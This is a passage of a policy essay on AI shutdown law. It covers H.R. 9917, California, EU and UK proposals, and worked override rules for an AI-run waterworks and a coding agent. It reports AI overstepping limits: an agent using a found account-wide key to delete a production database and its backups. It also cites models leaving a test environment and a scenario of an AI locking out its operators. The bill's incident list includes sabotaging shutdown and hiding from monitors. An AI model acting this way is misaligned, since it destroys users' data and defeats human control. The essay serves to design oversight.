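The cost test could also give a different result for the same model when cloud prices change. Suppose a model's development used computing power worth $120 million. If cloud prices then fell by 20 per cent, the same computing would cost $96 million, and the model might drop below the threshold without becoming any safer. The bill doesn't specify which year's prices to use. A drafter could fix the price at the date of training, or base the threshold on the amount of computation instead.

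The definition excludes companies that use their own models only internally. It would also exclude the mid-sized company in the Brown University scenario, which adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented machines, if that company earned too little or didn't offer the model to others. The bill places no duty on a data-centre owner that only rents out the machines, although the owner may be the only one able to cut the power to a single customer's racks.

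### What the companies must be able to do

Under H.R. 9917, a company must be able to:

1. stop inference, so that the model produces no more output;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky;
4. shut the system down.

The bill lists shutting down separately from stopping inference but doesn't define the difference. Shutting down might include ending a training run or disconnecting an agent's tools. Stopping a model can leave scheduled purchases and working passwords in place (see the section on AI agents), so a rule should name both.

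The power to suspend particular users could have helped in June, but only if Anthropic had been able to identify the users concerned.

The department must also consider requiring graduated measures matched to the risk. A company might slow (throttle) the model, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes throttling as a capability developers would be required to have, but the bill only requires the department to consider it, so the final rule could leave it out.

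The bill sets no time limit for any of these actions, so a company that needs six hours to find every copy of its model might still comply fully.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The Homeland Security Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
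- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

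Three of these require no injury or damage, so the government could act before anyone was hurt. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that it might cover trivial cases. An agent that books an unwanted hotel room has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The threshold for deaths and damage, by contrast, is very high. If criminals were planning an attack with a model that was following their instructions, the department might have to wait for the attack before it could order a shutdown, though it might still be able to persuade the company to suspend their accounts.

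All four definitions exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need an exclusion like this because they deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and reporting every instance would give officials more reports than they could handle. But the exclusion might also cover the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion still applied.

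The posted draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the poor fit. A better exclusion would cover only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident and may require any of the four actions. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable".

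Companies have 15 days to report an incident. That is enough time to write a useful account, but the department can't order a shutdown over an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI's process is much faster. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company told 31 members of Congress about its half-hour limit for checking serious alerts. A law could require an immediate telephone call, followed by a written report.

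A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't decide within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Keeping a dangerous model off during an appeal is sensible, but doing so increases the losses from a mistaken order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model. It also gives customers no right to appeal, even if they depend on the service.

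### Tests and fines

After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the department must verify this by audit, operating data, inspection or another forensic method. This guards against false reports of compliance. But because the check comes after an order, the first full test of a shutdown could take place during an emergency.

A company could face fines of up to $2 million for each day it violated the Act, and up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for violating the emergency provisions. A company with more annual revenue than that from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines for keeping it on. Defiance would still be risky, because the fines could exceed the company's profit from the model and the government could also seek a court order. But a fine tied to revenue would more strongly deter the largest companies.

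The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is generous for a paperwork violation such as a missing form. It could also let a company pay nothing after its software failed to carry out an emergency shutdown order, provided it repaired the fault within that time. A drafter should limit the excuse to faults that the company finds in its own tests and reports promptly, which would also give companies a reason to test.

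### Progress in Congress

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act and sought unanimous consent to advance it in September, but the Senate blocked the request (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single senator can block such a request, so the outcome is little evidence of how a full vote would go. Stanciuc, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Senator Josh Hawley's safety bill,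 or Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model before release avoids cutting off people who already depend on it. But if a danger appears after release, the government would still need the power to shut the model down.

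### California

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computation. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut down the training and every copy under its control. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. It therefore applied to the owners of the hardware, whom H.R. 9917 leaves out.

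Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. An expert report he commissioned recommended protections for whistleblowers but didn't mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. SB 53, the AI safety law Newsom signed in 2025, has no explicit shutdown requirement.

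He returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. On 18 September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed a state agency to study several changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. This proposal goes further than H.R. 9917 on testing, but the order places no duty on AI companies.

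The agency's recommendations followed on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Large developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and demonstrate that they could shut their models down.

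Letting the company act first is a good default because its staff know the system best. The law would still need a deadline, since a company could delay without refusing by promising to look into the problem.

The quality of the demonstration depends on who conducts it. A staff member of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. Under the recommendations, officials could assign auditors to companies, which would reduce the temptation to set an easy test. The auditors also need time to get started, and the executive order gives the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving verification organisations.

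The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". The new proposals would apply to AI developers, unlike the failed SB 833, which would have applied to state agencies that use AI to run infrastructure.

Congress could still restrict what California does. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The list doesn't mention shutdown, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, but a state could find it hard to run a shutdown programme without audits and reports. Under a November summary from one of the bill's sponsors, states could instead keep laws that protect people more than the federal rules do.

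### The European Union

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. This requirement applies to all high-risk systems, including those used in hiring.

The reference to a safe state is better than H.R. 9917's bare "shut down" because it makes the manufacturer consider what happens next. But the button and the "similar procedure" can both rely entirely on software. The article also sets no time limit for halting and doesn't require the stop to work when the main software has failed. An assessor can still ask the manufacturer to freeze that software and then use the stop. These duties apply to hiring and infrastructure from December 2027.

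A general-purpose model, like those behind the main chatbots, isn't automatically high-risk. It comes under separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in this category. If an evaluation raises serious concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

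These are product-safety powers and would be slow to use in an emergency. A provider could withdraw a model from the European market while continuing to run it elsewhere, so an agent on an American server could still attack a European hospital. The Act does not explicitly require providers of general-purpose models to maintain and test a shutdown capability, so the Commission might order a company to do something it had never practised.

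### Britain

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers organisations that provide essential services. In written evidence to Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, identified two gaps in the bill. It did not require operators to be able to disable an AI system before a crisis began, or to have a fallback that would keep the service running without it.

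PauseAI UK argued that an operator without a fallback has an incentive to leave a compromised system running, because shutting it down would cause a blackout. The argument is strong even for people who don't share the group's wider aims. A water company that can run its pumps without AI can switch the AI off at the first sign of trouble. Montana's legislature considered a similar pair of duties but dropped both before passing its Right to Compute Act. Anyone relying on the British proposal would need to check whether the bill's current text includes either duty.

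### Objections to a government off-switch

Requiring companies to be able to stop a model is separate from giving a government the power to order them to stop it. A speaker in Canadian parliamentary proceedings published by openparliament.ca argued that building an off-switch creates an option without requiring anyone to use it. Most objections are to the government's power to give orders, so a legislature persuaded by them could still require companies to maintain and test their ability to stop a model.

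Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

H.R. 9917 names the decision-maker and lists the possible actions, but its triggers are vague. They would be clearer if they described events investigators could check in a log, such as a model sending its weights to an outside computer or continuing to act after a stop command. Such a list would miss dangers nobody had foreseen. A law could cover these by allowing emergency orders that expire within days unless a judge extends them.

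Hackers could also target the switch, which was Nvidia's objection to kill switches in chips. That is a good reason not to give a government agency a remote control for every company's models. H.R. 9917 doesn't create one, because the department sends an order and the company carries it out. Companies can already turn off their own services, so the added risk comes mainly from forged orders and new remote connections. A company could call the department back on a known number and require two employees to approve a full shutdown, though both steps take time.

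The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. This scenario is a useful test for people drafting shutdown laws, although the article treats such scenarios as science fiction. H.R. 9917 would accept either a software switch, which would fail here if it needed those passwords, or a breaker on the servers' power supply, which would still work.

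Political abuse is harder to prevent with good engineering. A government could use a safety order to punish a company it disliked or pressure another country. The June order made developers and their customers worry about the government's willingness to intervene, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Some Europeans saw it as proof that Washington could switch off technology they relied on. Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or a disproportionate one, but nobody should read it as a deliberate kill switch against allies.

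Christakis may well be right about the motive, but foreign customers still lost access. The government did this without a shutdown law, so rejecting H.R. 9917 would not remove the danger of abuse. A good statute could reduce that danger by requiring written reasons, an expiry date and quick court review. H.R. 9917 provides for court review and a report to Congress, but it sets no deadline for the court's decision or the report. It also doesn't stop the government from using export law again.

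Finally, a shutdown can hurt people who depend on the model. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the June cut-off, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, harmed cyber defenders. H.R. 9917 addresses this by requiring the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backups. But the AI company may not know which of its customers are hospitals, or whether they can manage without the model. The law should therefore also require hospitals and utilities to prepare a fallback, and the shutdown order should give them time to switch unless the model is doing more harm than its sudden loss would.

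## Writing and testing an override requirement: a worked example

If a law requires utilities to prepare a fallback for their AI, somebody still has to write the detailed rule. Suppose an AI agent controls the pumps and the chlorine dose at a town's waterworks. Nobody is permanently on site. One operator looks after several plants by day and is on call from home at night. The town is invented, and the figures are illustrative.

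The plant treats 250 cubic metres of river water an hour. A dosing pump adds chlorine, normally 2 milligrams per litre. The water then spends about 90 minutes in a contact tank, where the chlorine kills germs, and leaves through an outlet valve. A reservoir in the town holds another four hours' supply. The agent reads a chlorine sensor and sends its settings to a programmable controller, which runs the equipment.

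### From the harm to the person who acts

**Naming the harms.** If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the agent keeps raising the dose. The dosing pump can deliver 5,000 grams an hour, which gives 20 milligrams per litre, ten times the normal dose. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, the agent cuts the dose and germs survive. The rule has to name both harms, because the obvious cure for overdosing is to cut the dose, which lets germs survive.

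**Choosing the safe state.** The Connecticut Department of Public Health's *Liquid Chemical Feed System Design and Installation Guidelines* (2008) recommend that chemical dosing shut down automatically on an alarm, except for chlorine. Stopping only the dosing pump would send undisinfected water to the town, so the safe state is dosing off, outlet valve shut and the town drawing on its reservoir. Idaho's *Section 58.01.08.300*, as published by Justia, lets some waterworks shut off the water automatically when disinfectant runs low, but only if they can maintain a pressure of 20 pounds per square inch and enough flow to fight fires. The invented town can meet such a condition for at most four hours, or less if there is a fire.

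**Choosing stop or fallback.** The plant needs a stop within 90 minutes and a manual fallback within the following four hours. For the fallback, the operator sets the dosing pump by hand and checks the water with a test kit. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), written by officials from ten US states and Ontario, has similar requirements for unattended plants that treat river or lake water. Staff must be able to run all the equipment manually, and the plant must shut down on any major alarm and not restart by itself. A drafter should take the wording from the 2022 edition, which is now current according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*.

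A button inside the plant's door cuts the current to the dosing pump and to the solenoid that holds the outlet valve open, so a spring shuts the valve. The operator can also send a stop command by phone and should try that first, but the command goes through the same controller as the agent's settings, so it can't serve as the required override. The alarm needs its own chlorine meter and phone connection because the agent's sensor may be the part that has failed.

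**Who acts.** The on-call operator acts without asking a manager. The Great Lakes standard requires a certified operator on standby "within a reasonable response time". A time budget shows how long that response can take.

### The time budget

Overdosed or undisinfected water reaches the first customers 90 minutes after the dosing fault.

| Minutes | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 10 | 10 |
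| Decide to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Travel to the plant | 40 | 70 |
| Press the button and check the valve | 10 | 10 |
| Total needed | 70 | 100 |
| Available | 90 | 90 |
| Left over | 20 | −10 |

The night plan fails by ten minutes because the operator has to get up, dress and drive from home. In the day plan, the stop comes five minutes too late if the operator brings the wrong gate key and waits 25 minutes for a colleague, so the margin would be too short under the nuclear regulators' method.

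| Remedy | Time left over at night | Rough yearly cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator on site every night | 55 minutes | $168,000 | An operator who is asleep or busy |
| A contact tank 125 cubic metres larger | 20 minutes | $10,000, before interest | An alarm that nobody answers |
| A hardwired limit on dosing | Nobody has to travel to stop an overdose | $2,000, plus needless stops | An agent that cuts the dose too far |

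The staffing figure assumes a five-minute walk to the button and 84 hours of night work a week, which takes 2.1 people at $80,000 each. An operator on site can also deal with problems that nobody foresaw.

The larger tank gives the operator another 30 minutes, whether the dose is too high or too low. But some water may pass through the tank faster than the rest, so the company should add a harmless tracer, such as salt, and time how soon it first reaches the outlet. The agent can also use up the extra time by pumping faster. At 375 cubic metres an hour, the original tank would give the operator only 60 minutes, so the rule also needs to set a maximum flow.

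The hardwired limit starts with a mechanical stop that holds the dosing pump to 800 grams an hour, or 3.2 milligrams per litre at the normal flow. But the agent also controls the water pumps, and if it cut the flow to 50 cubic metres an hour, the same 800 grams would produce 16 milligrams per litre. A flow switch can prevent this by cutting the dosing pump's power whenever the flow drops below 200 cubic metres an hour, which keeps the dose at or below 4 milligrams per litre. A second contact on the switch shuts the outlet valve, so that undosed water stays in the plant.

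Connecticut recommends wiring a flow switch in series with the dosing pump to prevent overdosing when the water stops. It also recommends feeding the pump from a day tank that holds no more than a 30-hour supply of chemical. The tank limits the total amount of chemical released in an overdose, but not its concentration in the water. At ten times the normal rate, the pump would empty a full tank in three hours, and all the water dosed in that time would be dangerous.

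The town should buy the limit and the larger tank. The limit protects against overdoses without anyone having to act, and the tank gives the operator time to deal with a dose that is too low.

### What the limit costs and saves

A faulty flow switch will sometimes stop the plant needlessly. One needless stop every two years, at $20,000 per stop, costs an average of $10,000 a year. One $5 million accident in 50 years costs an average of $100,000 a year, so a limit that prevented it would save ten times what the needless stops cost.

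Any one of these changes would wipe out that advantage:

- needless stops happen five times a year
- each needless stop costs $200,000, perhaps because a hospital has to cancel operations
- the accident would happen only once in 500 years
- the accident would cost only $500,000
- the limit prevents only one accident in ten.

Each of these is a tenfold change, but smaller errors can together reverse the result. If the accident would otherwise happen once in 150 years, and the limit prevents half of such accidents but stops the plant needlessly once a year, then the limit saves about $16,700 a year and costs $20,000. The accident rate is the weakest of these guesses, since nobody has 50 years of records from waterworks run by AI.

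The calculation also does not show who bears each cost. The water company pays for every needless stop, while the residents bear much of the cost of an accident. The company could therefore sensibly decline to fit a limit that would benefit the town, which is a good reason to make the limit mandatory. A US federal agency proposing such a rule would set out the costs and benefits under Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance. The office withdrew its 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

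### The test and the exceptions

Once a year, the operator should shut the outlet valve, send the plant's water to waste and switch off the main controller. The operator then sets the dosing pump to its maximum by hand and measures its output, which should not exceed 800 grams an hour. Next, with only safe water in the tank, the operator reopens the outlet valve and slowly reduces the flow. When the flow falls to 200 cubic metres an hour, the dosing pump should stop and the valve should shut. A separate, unannounced drill at night tests the alarm, the drive and the button.

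The Great Lakes standard also requires a plant to complete a demonstration of at least six months with a certified operator on duty before it runs unattended. The demonstration must include a deliberate test of each critical component. Staff must then check the communication and control system every week. The weekly check matters most for the alarm's phone connection, which could otherwise be dead for months without anyone noticing.

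The rule needs a few exceptions. After a storm, dirty river water may need more chlorine than the mechanical stop allows, so the operator needs a key to raise the stop. In a large fire, the fire service may want the outlet valve open whatever the water contains, if the company warns residents not to drink it. While a technician repairs the flow switch, the agent should be off and somebody should stay at the plant. Every exception should have an end time and a named person responsible, or a temporary bypass may become permanent.

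### The clause, written two ways

A design rule names the device:

> The operator shall fit each chlorine dosing pump with a lockable mechanical stop set at no more than 800 grams of chlorine an hour. The operator shall also fit a flow switch, wired in series with the pump's power supply, that disconnects the pump and closes the outlet valve when the flow falls below 200 cubic metres an hour. No programmable device may form part of this circuit.

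A performance rule names the result:

> At any hour, and with the AI agent and main controller disabled, the operator shall prevent water with less than 0.5 or more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre from leaving the contact tank. The operator shall complete any manual action within 70 minutes of the start of the fault, or within a longer time if the operator has shown that it leaves a 20-minute margin. The operator shall demonstrate this every year in an unannounced night drill.

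An inspector can check the design rule in a morning with a circuit diagram and a measuring tube. A missing switch is a violation even if nobody has been hurt, and the company knows exactly what to buy. But the figures suit only a plant of this size, and the clause does not cover an agent that stops dosing at normal flow. A named device may also prove inadequate. New Jersey requires an electrical interconnection between each chemical feeder and the well or service pump, but Connecticut does not accept a connection to the well pump's starter as the only protection against overdosing, presumably because a pump can be switched on without moving any water.

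The performance rule covers doses that are too low as well as too high, and lets the company use better equipment when it becomes available. It is harder to enforce because the inspector has to stage a fault, and a crew that passes one night may fail the next. After a real incident, the company and the regulator may disagree about when the 70 minutes began, so the rule should require time-stamped readings from the separate chlorine meter.

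### How regulators choose

Coglianese and Menzies (2017), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, warn that regulators rely too much on labels such as "prescriptive" and "performance-based", and on generic lists of their advantages. A table by Coglianese is more precise. It separates rules that command an action from those that demand a result, and rules aimed at one cause from those aimed at the whole problem. In the invented town, the four possibilities would be:

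| | Requires an action | Requires a result |
|---|---|---|
| One cause of harm | Fit this flow switch (prescriptive) | Keep chlorine within these limits (performance-based) |
| The whole problem | Write and follow a safety plan (management-based) | Do not harm your customers (general duty) |

Montana's requirement to write a risk policy belongs in the bottom left box, which helps explain why an operator could comply without a working override.

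The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, prefers performance standards because firms know their own operations better than regulators do, and because design standards can discourage or outlaw new solutions. That argument is strongest for large companies with their own engineers. A small waterworks may have one operator and no engineer, and would probably prefer a list of required parts. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* advises regulators to consider the problem, the industry and their own capacity to enforce the rule, and notes that they often combine several types of regulation.

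Some states already combine required results with specified methods. Illinois General Assembly's *Title 35* requires that chemicals not siphon or overfeed into the water, then lists acceptable ways to prevent it. The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality proposed adopting sections of the Great Lakes standard while letting applicants submit different designs that serve the purpose of the state's environmental law.

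The invented town should do the same. The performance rule would be binding. A company that fitted the stop and flow switch would satisfy the part about overdosing, but it would still have to pass the night drill, because those devices can't correct a dose that is too low.

### What an assessor should ask to see

1. **The wiring diagram.** The assessor traces the path from the button to the dosing pump and the outlet valve, then opens the cabinet to check that the wiring matches.
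2. **A test with the controller disabled.** The assessor watches it in person and chooses the moment. A company that offers only a simulation may never have tried the real thing.
3. **Drill records.** These should give the time for each step, including the slowest night. If every drill took place on a weekday morning, they say nothing about the 70-minute drive.
4. **The log of past use.** It should show every stop, every exception and who restarted the plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. Without that, an assessor can't tell whether the agent or the operator changed the dose.

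### The same steps for a cloud coding agent

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the data and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to the cloud provider Railway (Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, 2026). The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) adds that the agent used a long-lived key to the whole account, which it had found on a developer's machine.

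| Step | A reasonable answer | Where it becomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Lost data, leaked data or a broken service | The harm depends on which keys the agent finds; the waterworks agent controls only pumps and chlorine |
| Choose the safe state | The agent paused and the data intact | A pause halfway through a database change may leave the service broken |
| Choose stop or fallback | Pause the agent, then restore a backup | The agent may be able to delete the backup too |
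| Fix the path | A stop command and the withdrawal of the agent's keys | The path runs through several companies' software, which the customer can't inspect |
| Name who acts | The developer, then the cloud provider | Another company may control the provider's own service |
| Set the test | Delete a test database and restore it | An update to the model or the cloud service may change the result the next day |
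| Set the exceptions | Immediate deletion of leaked private data | An agent with the same permission can use the exception by mistake |

The drafter is therefore uncertain from the first step, and more so when naming who acts. As with a hosted model, different parties may own different intervention levels. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud took Railway itself offline by blocking its account, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). A company that rents from Railway may have no contract with Google and no way to reverse such a decision.

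Nobody can notice, understand and interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds, so the equivalent of an operator on site wouldn't work. The equivalent of the hardwired limit is an access key that can't delete live data, though software still enforces that restriction. A delay before deletion becomes final serves the same purpose as the larger tank.

Railway already had such a delay, but only for deletions made from its dashboard. Until the accident, a volume deleted there remained recoverable for 48 hours, while the same command sent directly took effect at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that most of the screens people click through made destructive actions hard to do by accident and easy to undo, but agents tend to send commands directly. Railway recovered PocketOS's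 data and extended the delay to direct commands.

A 48-hour delay is more than long enough for a live database, because customers will complain within minutes. It may be too short for an archive. If an agent deletes an archive at 6 pm on Friday, the delay ends at 6 pm on Sunday, 15 hours before staff return at 9 am on Monday.

The delay also applies only when a whole volume is deleted. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios" for this reason.

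A performance rule avoids having to list every such command:

> For seven days after an AI agent deletes or alters data, the company shall be able to restore the data from a copy that none of the agent's credentials can change.

An assessor can test this on a duplicate system by using the agent's credentials to destroy everything they give access to, then timing how long the company takes to restore the data. The rule would have covered the PocketOS deletion, but it can't help if an agent sends customer records to a stranger. To prevent that, the company has to deny the agent access to the records or block it from sending them.
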